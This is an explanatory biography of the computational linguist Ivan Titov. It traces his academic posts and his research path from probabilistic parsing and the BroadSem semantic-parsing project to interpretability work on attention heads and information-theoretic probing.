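# Ivan Titov: academic career and path from parsing to interpretability

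## Who is Ivan Titov, and what posts has he held?

Ivan Titov is a computer scientist and a professor at the University of Edinburgh and the University of Amsterdam. His field is natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can analyse and produce human language. He started out building programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. Much of his later work concerns which parts of a neural network matter, what information they carry, and how to correct a single fact that a trained network gets wrong. On his homepage, he now lists semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning) under "earlier interests". His current themes include interpretability, the editing of knowledge in language models, and communication between models.

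Parsing means automatically recovering the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "The board rewarded the clerk with a pension," the pension could be the reward or something the clerk already had. The two readings have different structures, so a parser has to choose between them. A typical parser scores the possible structures and returns the best one as a tree, which a linguist can read and dispute.

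Most NLP systems today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic arranged in layers. The numbers that control this arithmetic come from training on data, not from a programmer. At each layer, the network encodes a word or text as a list of numbers, called its representation. The word "bank" may enter the first layer with the same numbers every time, but by the later layers its representation in a sentence about rivers differs from its representation in a sentence about loans.

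Nobody labels those numbers. A network that translates English into Russian produces a translation but no parse tree to show whether or how it handled the grammar. Interpretability is research on what a neural network computes and why it produces its outputs.

### Degrees and posts

Titov trained first as a mathematician. According to his online CV, *Bio*, he studied applied mathematics and informatics at St Petersburg State Polytechnical University from 1997 to 2003, earning bachelor's and master's degrees and an award for top graduates, which he equates with the best 1%. His thesis there, advised by N.N. Vassiliev of the Steklov Institute of Mathematics, was on communication spanning trees. The problem is to connect all the points of a network without loops while minimizing the total cost of traffic between them. Finding the best tree gets very hard as the network grows, so the thesis dealt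 with approximate solutions as well as the difficulty of exact ones.

Titov began working on language during his PhD in computer science at the University of Geneva, where he studied under James Henderson from 2003 to 2008 and wrote a thesis on probabilistic models for parsing. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Dan Roth at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. In 2009 he moved to Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, to run his own group within a research cluster on multimodal computing and interaction (MMCI).

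Titov joined the University of Amsterdam in 2013. He took a post at the University of Edinburgh in 2017 and kept his Amsterdam one. In 2022 he was also a visiting research scientist at Google, in Amsterdam and Berlin. He made short visits to the Montreal research centres Mila and IVADO in early 2026, and to the University of Washington in Seattle that spring.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
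|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | St Petersburg State Polytechnical University | BSc and MSc, applied mathematics and informatics |
| 2003–2008 | University of Geneva | PhD, computer science |
| 2008–2009 | University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2009–2013 | Saarland University | Independent research group leader (W2) |
| 2013–2016 | University of Amsterdam | Assistant professor (UD) |
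| 2016–2024 | University of Amsterdam | Associate professor (UHD) |
| 2017–2022 | University of Edinburgh | Reader |
| 2022 | Google, Amsterdam and Berlin | Visiting research scientist |
| 2022– | University of Edinburgh | Full professor (personal chair) |
| 2024– | University of Amsterdam | Full professor (hoogleraar, co-opted) |

### When he became a full professor

Titov became a full professor at Edinburgh in 2022 and at Amsterdam in 2024. His CV heads these entries "Full Professor" with the dates "2017 –" and "2013 –", but those are the years he joined each university. The CV lists his earlier ranks after each heading.

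The University of Amsterdam's register of professors, the Album Academicum, independently supports the Amsterdam date. Its entry for Ivan Andreyevich Titov reads "professor since 2024". The register is a good check because, according to the university's *Professors*, it covers everyone who has held the title there or at the university's predecessor since 1632. The outside evidence for the Edinburgh date is less precise. ELLIS (2024), a European network of AI researchers, was already calling him "Professor and Personal Chair" at Edinburgh in January 2024, which is consistent with a promotion in 2022 but doesn't confirm the year.

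The ranks come from three national systems and do not match exactly. Titov's title at Saarland was independent group leader, which means that he ran the group himself and did not work under a senior professor. The job was graded W2, the middle of the three German pay grades for professors. In the Netherlands, a *universitair docent* (UD) is an assistant professor, a *universitair hoofddocent* (UHD) is an associate professor, and a *hoogleraar* is a full professor.

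Reader is an older British rank between senior lecturer and professor, which universities traditionally gave for research. The American equivalent is probably associate professor. So between 2017 and 2022 Titov was one rank below full professor at both of his universities. For about two years after that, he was a full professor in Edinburgh and an associate professor in Amsterdam.

The University of Edinburgh's *Prof Ivan Titov* (2024) lists him as holding the Personal Chair of Natural Language Processing. A personal chair is a professorship that a university creates for a particular person, usually by promotion, whereas an established chair is filled again when its holder leaves. *Promotions success for PPLS academics*, the university's announcement of promotions in another of its schools, lists "sustained achievement of the highest distinction" and sustained international recognition among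 the essential criteria for a personal chair. The university's Senate approves the appointments.

Titov adds the word "co-opted" to his Amsterdam title, and its meaning is less clear. It usually describes someone brought into a body from outside. The University of Amsterdam does not include it among the kinds of professor it describes, which are full professors, professors by special appointment, and a small group of University Professors. Titov is most likely a full professor in rank whose main job is elsewhere.

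### One researcher, two institutes

Titov belongs to the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam and to the similarly named Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation (ILCC) in Edinburgh, which is part of the School of Informatics.

While Titov was a Reader, ILLC announced in *Ivan Titov's position at UvA extended* that it was renewing his "dual appointment", and it described the Amsterdam post as part-time. The University of Amsterdam's staff page, *Prof. dr. I.A. (Ivan) Titov*, lists his Edinburgh post as *hoogleraar, deeltijd* (professor, part-time), so by these two descriptions he is part-time at both universities. The staff page puts Edinburgh under "ancillary activities", a heading Dutch universities use for any job a professor holds elsewhere, whether or not it is a minor one. ILLC's page *Prof.dr Ivan Titov* gives his office as "L6.52 / Edinburgh".

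Edinburgh appears to be the larger of Titov's two posts. He has leadership roles there and refers prospective PhD students to ILCC and two Edinburgh training centres. He is also active in Amsterdam, where ILLC lists him on two current projects, one about modularity in neural networks and the other a laboratory with the travel company Booking.com.

His co-authors also reflect this arrangement. The University of Amsterdam's list of his publications includes many papers with Mirella Lapata, Shay Cohen and Rico Sennrich, all of whom were on the Edinburgh faculty in 2020. It also includes a series of papers with Wilker Aziz, a colleague in Amsterdam. Aziz co-wrote several of the papers on explaining and editing networks, and Sennrich co-wrote several that analyse translation models, so Titov's interpretability work developed in both places.

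### Directing, chairing and editing

His largest administrative job has been with the Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) in NLP at Edinburgh. A CDT admits PhD students in yearly cohorts and teaches them together while each works on a thesis. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for most of the Centre, which opened in September 2019. The University of Edinburgh's *UKRI* page lists funding for five cohorts over eight years. The university planned for about 12 to 15 students per cohort, or 60 to 75 in all, on a four-year programme covering subjects ranging from linguistics and machine learning to ethics.

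As director of the CDT, Titov coordinates student recruitment and selection, the students' group research projects, and relations with the Bayes Centre, the university's hub for data science and AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Management Team*. But Lapata, the CDT's president, oversees the scientific programme and deals with UKRI and the external advisory board.

The centre has closed to new students, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Unlocking Language, Shaping the Future*, which refers applicants to a successor, the CDT in Designing Responsible NLP. In a presentation for applicants, the University of Edinburgh (2025) introduced John Vines as the successor's director and Lapata as co-director. *Designing Responsible NLP*, from Design Informatics, lists Titov among the other researchers on the project, which runs from April 2024 to September 2033.

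He holds two further directorships in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which links machine learning researchers across Europe through local units and programmes on particular subjects. ELLIS's *Ivan Titov* lists him as a fellow, a unit director and a programme director. He directs the Edinburgh unit, which works mainly on machine learning and NLP. In October 2020, when he was the unit's deputy director, the University of Edinburgh's *ELLIS Launches Fellow Programme in NLP* reported that he would also help run the new programme.

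That programme was the network's twelfth. ELLIS (2020) named Titov, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and André Martins of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon to direct it. Its members came from 15 European institutions, and one of its two stated aims was to bring the NLP and machine learning communities closer. Titov still co-directs it, and in February 2026 he helped organise its workshop in Venice.

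He has chaired conferences in both of those communities. A program chair runs the selection of papers, which largely decides what gets published in computer science, because conferences there have much of the importance that journals have in other fields. In 2018 Titov and Anna Korhonen of Cambridge chaired the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL, 2018). In 2021 he was a program chair of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a much larger meeting and one of the main venues for research on neural networks. According to ICLR, his fellow program chairs were Alice Oh of KAIST and Naila Murray of Facebook AI Research, and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft was senior program chair. In 2026 he co-chaired the committee that chose the best papers at EMNLP, one of the leading NLP conferences.

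Titov's editorial work has the same split. He is an action editor for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and for *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL). An action editor handles individual submissions and recommends a decision on each. TACL's *About the Journal* compares the job to that of a conference area chair, except that the editor can also send a paper back for revision and a second round of review. Terms at TACL last two years and are renewable.

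Titov is a former Turing Fellow, a title from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The short biography in his CV still lists him as a current fellow, but his homepage, which has news from as late as October 2026, lists him as a "former Turing Fellow".

### Other researchers with the same name

At least one other Ivan Titov publishes in computer science. He received his PhD from Heidelberg University in 2024 and works on the theory of computation, particularly on real numbers that a computer program can approximate step by step. The bibliographic site CSAuthors lists the two men separately. The NLP researcher's entry has at least 129 papers between 2005 and 2025 and a 2008 PhD from Geneva, while the Heidelberg theorist's has at least four works, the first from 2020.

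Other databases are less reliable at separating researchers with the same name. Rankless's *Ivan Titov* profile lists 68 papers on NLP techniques and 16 on shape memory alloys, which are metals that return to an earlier shape when heated. The co-authors it lists, including Lapata, Sennrich and Aziz, worked with the Titov of Edinburgh and Amsterdam. Someone else almost certainly wrote the alloy papers, and presumably also the articles in *Physical Review B* and the *Journal of Applied Physics*. Any publication or citation total for him from such a source will be too high.

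## How did his research on parsing lead to the BroadSem project?

BroadSem ("Induction of Broad-Coverage Semantic Parsers") was a European project that Titov led from 2016 to 2022. It aimed to build a program that could learn, mostly from unlabelled text, to turn text on any subject into a formal representation of its meaning. Titov came to this aim through his work on grammatical parsing. In his PhD he tried to free parser designers from choosing features by hand, and in Saarbrücken he tried to reduce the need for the thousands of hand-annotated sentences that parsers learn from.

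### The Geneva parser

Statistical parsers of the 2000s learned from treebanks, collections of sentences whose syntax trees people had drawn by hand. Most of these parsers scored a candidate tree by adding up the weights of its features, such as the grammar rules it used. Training determined each feature's weight, but a designer had to pick the features. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploiting non-linear probabilistic models in natural language parsing and reranking* (2008), Titov objected that such parsers are expensive to build and hard to move to a new language or subject. If the designer leaves out a useful feature, the parser can't learn it.

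His remedy was latent variables, quantities that a model assumes but that never appear in the data. The designer provides slots for features, and training determines what goes into them. *Constituent Parsing with Incremental Sigmoid Belief Networks* (Titov and Henderson, 2007) had presented the thesis's main model the year before.

The parser builds a tree through a sequence of small decisions. It keeps unread words in a queue and unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack. It can shift the next word onto the stack, project a new node above the top item, or attach the top item to the one beneath it. To parse "Bill sells fresh oranges", an example from the thesis, it shifts "Bill", projects a noun phrase over it, and projects a sentence node over that. It shifts "sells" and projects a verb phrase, then shifts "fresh", projects another noun phrase and shifts "oranges". Four attachments join the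 pieces, which makes twelve decisions in all. The probability of the tree $T$ is the product of the probabilities of its decisions, each one depending on all the decisions before it:

$$P(T)=\prod_t P(D_t \mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1})$$

Because this history keeps growing, most parsers used only a few hand-picked facts about it. In 2003, Henderson built a neural network that compressed the whole history into a list of numbers, but he and Titov later noted that those numbers lacked "any principled interpretation".

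In their new model, each step has a vector of latent variables that summarises the history so far. Each variable is a feature that is either on (1) or off (0). The probability that variable $s_i$ is on depends on a weighted sum of the earlier variables $s_j$ that link to it, which the logistic sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(s_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_j J_{ij}s_j\right)}$$

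The weights $J_{ij}$ come from training. The links depend on the partial tree, so a step can link to a much earlier one. For example, after the parser builds and attaches a verb's long object, the stack looks just as it did before the object began, and the new state links directly to that earlier state, however many words lie between. The network is "incremental" because these links depend on the parser's decisions and can't be drawn until it makes them.

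To compute a decision's probability exactly, the parser would have to sum over every combination of the latent variables. Titov and Henderson used 40 binary variables per step, which gives about a trillion combinations for a single step. So they used a mean field approximation, which treats the variables as independent and tracks only the probability that each one is on.

Titov and Henderson tried two versions. The simpler one computes these probabilities once, working forward from earlier steps, and they showed that its arithmetic is identical to that of Henderson's 2003 network. This explained the network's mysterious numbers, since each number is roughly the probability that some hidden feature is present, though the mathematics doesn't show which feature. The more accurate version also updates the current step's probabilities as the parser makes each part of a decision, such as whether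 to project a node and then which label to give it. It doesn't update the probabilities for earlier steps, because updating them all would take too long.

Titov and Henderson trained both versions on 9,753 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of at most 15 words and tested them on 603. They scored the parsers by F1, which combines the share of a parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. The more accurate version scored 90.0 and the neural network 89.1. Eugene Charniak's parser from 2000 scored 90.1. It was the most accurate generative parser (one that models the sentence and its tree together) on the standard test. The difference between 90.0 and 90.1 was not statistically significant.

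However, training on these short sentences took almost six days on a desktop computer, and Titov and Henderson expected training on the full corpus to take about three months. The method also still needed some manual design, because someone had to choose which kinds of earlier step to link. Titov and Henderson reused the pattern from Henderson's network.

They argued that if a closer approximation to the model parses better, the model is probably a good description of parsing. This assumes that the revised version was a closer approximation. In his thesis, Titov tested that assumption on artificial data generated by similar but simpler networks, for which he could estimate the best achievable accuracy. The forward-only version averaged 80.5% and the revised version 81.0%, closing just over a quarter of the gap to the estimated ceiling of 82.3%.

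In *Fast and Robust Multilingual Dependency Parsing with a Generative Latent Variable Model*, Titov and Henderson (2007) also adapted the model to dependency parsing, which links words directly to one another instead of grouping them into phrases. They entered a competition at that year's CoNLL conference in which each team had to parse several languages. They scored above average in every language and came third overall.

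But a parser that learns its own features still needs a treebank to train on. Titov noted in his thesis that parsers trained on one kind of text do far worse on another, and that most domains will never have large annotated corpora. He significantly improved his newspaper parser's results on other kinds of writing by adapting it with a small amount of labelled text from each, but this still meant labelling some text for every new domain.

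### Learning roles from unlabelled text

Titov was already working with unlabelled text by the time he finished in Geneva. He and Ryan McDonald of Google wrote *Modeling Online Reviews with Multi-grain Topic Models* (2008). A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together. When applied to reviews, standard topic models often pick out broad differences between products, such as the brand. Titov and McDonald added local topics that cover only a few neighbouring sentences, and these came closer to what reviewers rate, such as a restaurant's staff.

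In *PhD and PostDoc positions in Machine Learning for NLP, Saarland University, Germany*, Titov (2009) advertised jobs in his new Saarland group and promised work on "minimizing feature engineering", as in his thesis, and on "abundant but indirect supervision". The second aim led most clearly to his work with Alexandre Klementiev on semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom in a sentence.

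In both "Mary opened the door" and "The door was opened by Mary", Mary does the opening and the door is what opens, although their grammatical positions are swapped. A supervised labeller learns to identify these roles from sentences in which people have marked them. In *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised Semantic Role Induction*, Titov and Klementiev (2012) argued that such data is scarce and expensive, that even the largest collections have low coverage, and that labellers perform much worse on text from a new domain.

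Their program first describes each phrase by its grammatical position: whether the verb is active or passive, which side of the verb the phrase is on, its syntactic relation, and any preposition. Mary is "active, left, subject" in the first sentence and "passive, right, *by*" in the second. It then sorts each verb's positions into clusters, one for each role.

The model groups positions by the words that fill them across a large body of text. People tend to appear to the left of active "opened" and after "by" in the passive, while doors, boxes and books fill the other two positions. The model favours clusters whose members share a narrow range of words and penalises a clustering that makes the same role appear twice with one verb.

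The model also needs a prior on the number of roles. Titov and Klementiev used the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers (here, grammatical positions) enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table (a role). Customer $i$ joins a table that already has $N_k$ people with probability $N_k/(i-1+\alpha)$ and starts a new one with probability $\alpha/(i-1+\alpha)$. Titov and Klementiev set $\alpha$ to 0.001, which strongly favours a few roles with many positions each.

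A second version of the model shares what it learns between verbs. "Change" is hard because almost anything can change or cause a change, so many of the same words appear in each position. "Defrost" is easier because few things can be defrosted. Both verbs allow the same switch between active and passive, so clear evidence from "defrost" can help the model analyze "change".

With hand-corrected parse trees, the best version of the model scored 83.0 on F1, which here measures how well the clusters match human role labels. The best earlier method scored 80.1, barely above the 79.5 of a crude baseline that equates each syntactic relation with a role. When the trees came from an automatic parser, the scores fell to 78.8 for the new model, 77.3 for the earlier method and 73.9 for the baseline.

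The method didn't need role labels, but it still relied on parse trees, and automatic parsers learn from treebanks. Its descriptions were also too coarse to distinguish some roles. It describes the door in "The door opened" and Mary in "Mary opened the door" as "active, left, subject", so the program has to give them the same role. Titov and Klementiev knew this and kept the scheme partly to compare their results with earlier work.

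### The Google award

In 2013 Titov won a Google award for research on natural language understanding. ILLC's *Ivan Titov receives Google NLU Focused Award* gives the amount as 140,000 dollars, for a project called "Learning to Reason by Exploiting Grounded Text Collections". It was one of six projects that shared more than 1.2 million dollars, according to Ciaramita and Harper (2013) in *Natural Language Understanding-focused awards announced*. Google wanted to move beyond identifying the people and places in a text to working out what the text said about them.

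In *Mining for meaning*, a July 2013 piece for a general audience, Titov explained that his group's model simulates how people write, and that the computer then runs the process in reverse on a text to "uncover its meaning or even intent of the writer". Instead of writing the rules itself, the group used about a hundred computers to extract them from millions of sentences in collections such as Wikipedia.

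The article's example was "John has just graduated from Saarland University. He is now working for Google." A program can extract from the text that John graduated from Saarland and works for Google. Titov's model was also meant to conclude that he had studied at Saarland, very probably in computer science. Neither sentence mentions his field of study, so the model has to combine them with a pattern learned from other texts.

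### The Vidi and ERC grants

Titov then received two larger grants. One was a Vidi, a Dutch grant that lets an experienced researcher develop a new line of work and hire people for it, for the project "Scaling Semantic Parsing to Unrestricted Domains". The other was the European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant that paid for BroadSem. The two proposals were based on the same diagnosis, stated in nearly the same words. ILLC published the summary of the Vidi project, and the BroadSem summary is in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

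In both proposals, Titov argued that applications such as question answering and summarisation were stuck because no program could accurately work out the meaning of ordinary text. He acknowledged in the Vidi summary that semantic parsers did fairly well in closed domains, such as questions to a database, where the range of possible meanings is small, but open text has no such limit. He blamed the reliance on human annotation, because accurate open-domain parsing would require more of it than anyone could feasibly produce. In both proposals, he planned to have parsers learn mainly from raw text instead.

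BroadSem was the more ambitious of the two. It still used labelled data and linguistic knowledge as guides, but it added reasoning. Titov planned to connect facts across sentences, across documents, and between documents and knowledge bases (large stores of facts in a fixed format). He would then train the parser and a reasoning model together, so that the parser's output would be useful for drawing conclusions, as in the example of John and his degree but on a much larger scale.

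Titov worked at the University of Amsterdam when he won the grant in late 2015, and ILLC's *ERC Starting Grants awarded to Floris Roelofsen and Ivan Titov* counted it among the university's successes. But CORDIS gives an Edinburgh address for the host institution, probably because the grant was personal and moved with him.

The budget fits that explanation. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Induction of Broad-Coverage Semantic Parsers*, a copy of the EU's project data, lists a total of 1,457,185 euros, of which 1,238,212 went to Edinburgh. The remaining 219,000 or so presumably paid for the project's start in Amsterdam. BroadSem began on 1 May 2016 and was due to end on 30 April 2021, but CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* covers work up to 30 April 2022.

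### Graph convolutional networks

One of the project's first results was a way to give a neural network the grammatical structure of a sentence. The usual networks for language at the time were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time. In "Mary, who had lost her keys twice that week, opened the door", eight words separate "Mary" from the verb "opened", but a dependency tree links the two directly.

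Diego Marcheggiani and Titov used this in *Encoding Sentences with Graph Convolutional Networks for Semantic Role Labeling* (2017). An LSTM first gives every word a representation. A graph convolutional layer then updates each word using its neighbours in the tree:

$$h_v^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)} g_{u,v}\big(V_{\mathrm{dir}(u,v)}\,h_u+b_{\mathrm{lab}(u,v)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the representation of word $v$, and $N(v)$ contains the word and its neighbours. The layer multiplies each neighbour's representation $h_u$ by one of three matrices $V$, depending on whether the link runs from a head word to its dependent, from a dependent to its head, or from the word to itself. It then adds a vector $b$ specific to the grammatical label, such as "subject" or "object". ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One layer passes information between immediate neighbours, and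 each further layer extends the reach by one link.

The gate $g_{u,v}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales each neighbour's contribution. Automatic parsers make mistakes, so some links in the tree are wrong, and the gate lets the network learn to give unreliable links less weight.

On the standard benchmark, from the 2009 CoNLL competition, this labeller scored 88.0 F1 in English and 82.5 in Chinese, both the best reported at the time. Averaging three copies of the English model raised its score to 89.1. Marcheggiani, Anton Frolov and Titov had built an LSTM labeller without syntax earlier that year, which scored 87.7 in English and 81.2 in Chinese. The tree added only 0.3 points in English, evidently because the LSTM already got most of the information it needed from word order.

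The idea was also useful beyond grammar. Thomas Kipf and Max Welling, also in Amsterdam, had developed the version of graph convolutional networks that Marcheggiani and Titov adapted. They worked with Titov, Michael Schlichtkrull and others on *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), which applied the method to knowledge bases. In these, the nodes are things like people and cities, and the links are relations such as "born in". The network has a separate matrix for each type of relation and predicts missing facts from existing ones. On one standard test, the graph layers improved results by 29.8% over the same prediction method without them. BroadSem and the Vidi grant helped pay for this work, which was a direct step towards connecting text with knowledge bases.

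Marcheggiani and Titov later returned to constituent trees, the kind the Geneva parser produced, in *Graph Convolutions over Constituent Trees for Syntax-Aware Semantic Role Labeling* (2019). The nodes in these trees are whole phrases instead of single words.

### What BroadSem delivered on parsing

*Periodic Reporting for period 1* (Opendata, web and dolomites), the project's report on its first twelve months, listed a role labeller, a method for recognising when different expressions refer to the same thing, and the graph networks. The labeller was the simple one that did not use syntax. It did better than comparable systems in several languages, and it beat all earlier ones by a wide margin on text unlike its training data. Titov had complained about poor performance on such text since his thesis. But the labeller learned from labelled sentences, and the report presented it as a component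 for later stages, when the project would turn to larger amounts of text.

Some of Titov's later work reduced the need for labels. In 2018 Chunchuan Lyu and Titov built a parser for Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts. Its training data paired sentences with graphs but didn't show which words matched which parts of the graph, so they treated the matching as a latent variable. In 2019 Caio Corro and Titov trained a syntactic parser on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled sentences. The same year Bailin Wang, Titov and Mirella Lapata trained a semantic parser to translate questions about tables into small programs, using only the correct answers to guide the search for programs that produced them.

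These results fall short of the original goal of a broad-coverage semantic parser learned mainly from raw text. The AMR parser and the role labellers handled open text but needed human annotation of meaning. Wang's parser did not need that annotation, but it handled questions about tables, a closed domain where semantic parsers already worked fairly well. CORDIS's *Induction of Broad-Coverage Semantic Parsers* lists just over 50 papers from the project, and none of their titles describes a parser that meets the goal.

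One likely reason is that the field found another use for raw text. From 2018, networks such as Google's BERT learned to fill in missing words in huge amounts of text, which improved many applications without any explicit representation of meaning. Titov had been right that the labels would never suffice, but progress in these applications did not depend on semantic parsers, as he had expected it to.

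The range of the papers suggests that his group adjusted its plans during the project. Nine titles mention semantic parsing, semantic role labelling or AMR, and 13 mention translation. Several other papers, mostly from 2019 onwards, are about interpreting or editing neural networks, which the project summary had not mentioned.

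## How did interpretability enter his work between 2019 and 2021?

Interpretability entered Titov's work mainly through machine translation, while BroadSem was still running. He and his collaborators looked for grammar inside neural translation systems. By 2021 they had also developed ways to measure how easily information can be extracted from a network's representations, to find which words a prediction depends on, and to change one fact in a trained model.

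BroadSem was one of several funders of this research. CORDIS lists papers on attention heads (2019), probing (2020), masking (2020) and knowledge editing (2021) among the project's publications. All four papers acknowledge both the BroadSem grant and Titov's Vidi grant, and the papers on masking and editing also acknowledge the software company SAP and a second EU project.

Most of the work came from two collaborations. Elena Voita, who was at the Russian technology company Yandex in 2019, is the first author of seven papers on the list, and Rico Sennrich co-wrote six of them. Nicola De Cao, who was affiliated with both of Titov's universities, co-wrote six papers on the list, five of them with Wilker Aziz.

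### Attention heads in translation models

In 2018 Voita, Titov and two colleagues reported that a translation model had learned to work out what a word such as "it" refers to, a task called anaphora resolution. In 2019 they looked for signs that translation models also learn grammar.

Their models were Transformers, the design behind most current language models. A Transformer's encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation. Both use attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on other words. An attention head is one unit of this mechanism. For each word, it assigns a weight to every word in the sentence, with the weights adding up to one, and then averages information from those words in these proportions:

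$$\mathrm{head}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold three transformations of the words' representations. Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ gives a score for every pair of words, and $d_k$, the length of each row of $K$, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and $V$ holds the information that the head averages.

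In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied which of an encoder's 48 heads, eight in each of six layers, matter for translation and what they do. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs for each language from WMT, a standard translation benchmark, and another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles. They then traced the models' predictions back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more than the rest.

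Many of the important heads had a recognisable role. A "positional" head gave its largest weight to the adjacent word on one particular side at least 90% of the time. "Syntactic" heads linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. One head in the first layer favoured the rarest words in the sentence.

The researchers identified syntactic heads by counting how often a head's largest attention weight linked two words that an automatic parser also linked. Related words often sit at a typical distance from each other, so to count as syntactic, a head had to do at least 10% better than a baseline that always guessed the most common distance. In the English–Russian WMT model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the baseline. The evidence was much weaker for adjectives, where the best head for getting from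 a noun to its adjective was right 74% of the time and the baseline 72%.

Voita and colleagues then tested whether the model could do without the other heads. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate, $g_i$, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i P(g_i\neq 0)$$

They made each gate a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between, and penalised the probability that it is not 0. This probability changes smoothly, so gradients can guide the small adjustments through which a neural network learns. The number of open gates changes only in jumps, so they could not penalise it directly. Raising $\lambda$ closes more gates.

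On the English–Russian WMT data, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The full model scored about 29.6. On subtitles, they removed 44 heads and lost 0.25 points. Heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads in every role.

The main limitation is that the encoder kept training as heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over some of their functions. Voita and colleagues observed this when positional heads began to track syntax too. Their result shows how few heads a trained encoder needs after it adjusts, but it doesn't show that the other 38 did nothing. Extra heads also seem to help during training. The pruned WMT model, with 26 of the 144 heads in the whole model left, scored 28.90, while a model trained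 from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

More recent theory offers a possible reason for the surplus heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention that needs roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data and can lose most of the others. But *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) points to evidence that a head's effect can depend on context, which a single gate per head can't capture if its setting is the same for every sentence.

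### Probing by compression

Researchers commonly test what a network's representation contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from it, such as each word's part of speech. The network stays fixed. If the probe is accurate, they often conclude that the representation encodes parts of speech.

But the probe may have learned the answers by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to check for this. They gave each word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them.

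In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov ran this check on ELMo, a pretrained language model, using sentences from a standard parsing treebank. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% for real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% for random tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random tags better than real ones.

Their alternative accounts for how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe can help because a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so a confident correct prediction takes far fewer bits than a confident mistake.

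In the "online" version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total cost is:

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{b=2}^{B}\log_2 p_{b-1}(Y_b\mid X_b)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $B$ is the number of blocks. There is no probe yet for the first block, so each of its $t_1$ labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits to encode. For each later block $b$, $Y_b$ stands for the labels, $X_b$ stands for their representations, and $p_{b-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on all earlier blocks.

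Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each either "noun" or "not a noun". Without a probe they would cost 1,000 bits. With two invented representations, A and B, the costs might be:

| Labels sent | Bits with A | Bits with B |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 100, no probe | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Next 300 | 60 | 210 |
| Last 500 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 280 | 480 |

The last 500 labels take the same number of bits to encode with both representations, and the final probes are equally accurate. But the probe trained on A is already good after 100 labels, while the one trained on B needs several hundred. The extra 200 bits for B measure that difference, which final accuracy doesn't show.

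For ELMo, code length separated real parts of speech from random tags at every layer:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousand bits, real tags | Thousand bits, random tags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Code length also gave more stable results than accuracy. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

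They obtained similar results with a second code, which includes the probe's weights in the code length. It simplifies by treating the weights as independent, as Titov and Henderson had done with the latent features of the Geneva parser. It also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. When the probe was applied to the lowest layer, its two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 33 and 49 for real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for random ones.

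They tested other tasks, including semantic role labelling. They compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the lowest layer. A probe on the layer just above the lowest scored 91.9% with the trained network and 84.4% with the random one, which makes the random network look quite capable. The code length was 212,000 bits for the trained network and 365,000 bits for the random one.

A short code shows that a probe can easily extract the labels, but not that the network uses that information. The code's length also depends on how the probe learns, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out for online codes in general. The paper considers online codes particularly suitable for studying how networks adapt to new tasks, because they need no separate estimate of a network's complexity.

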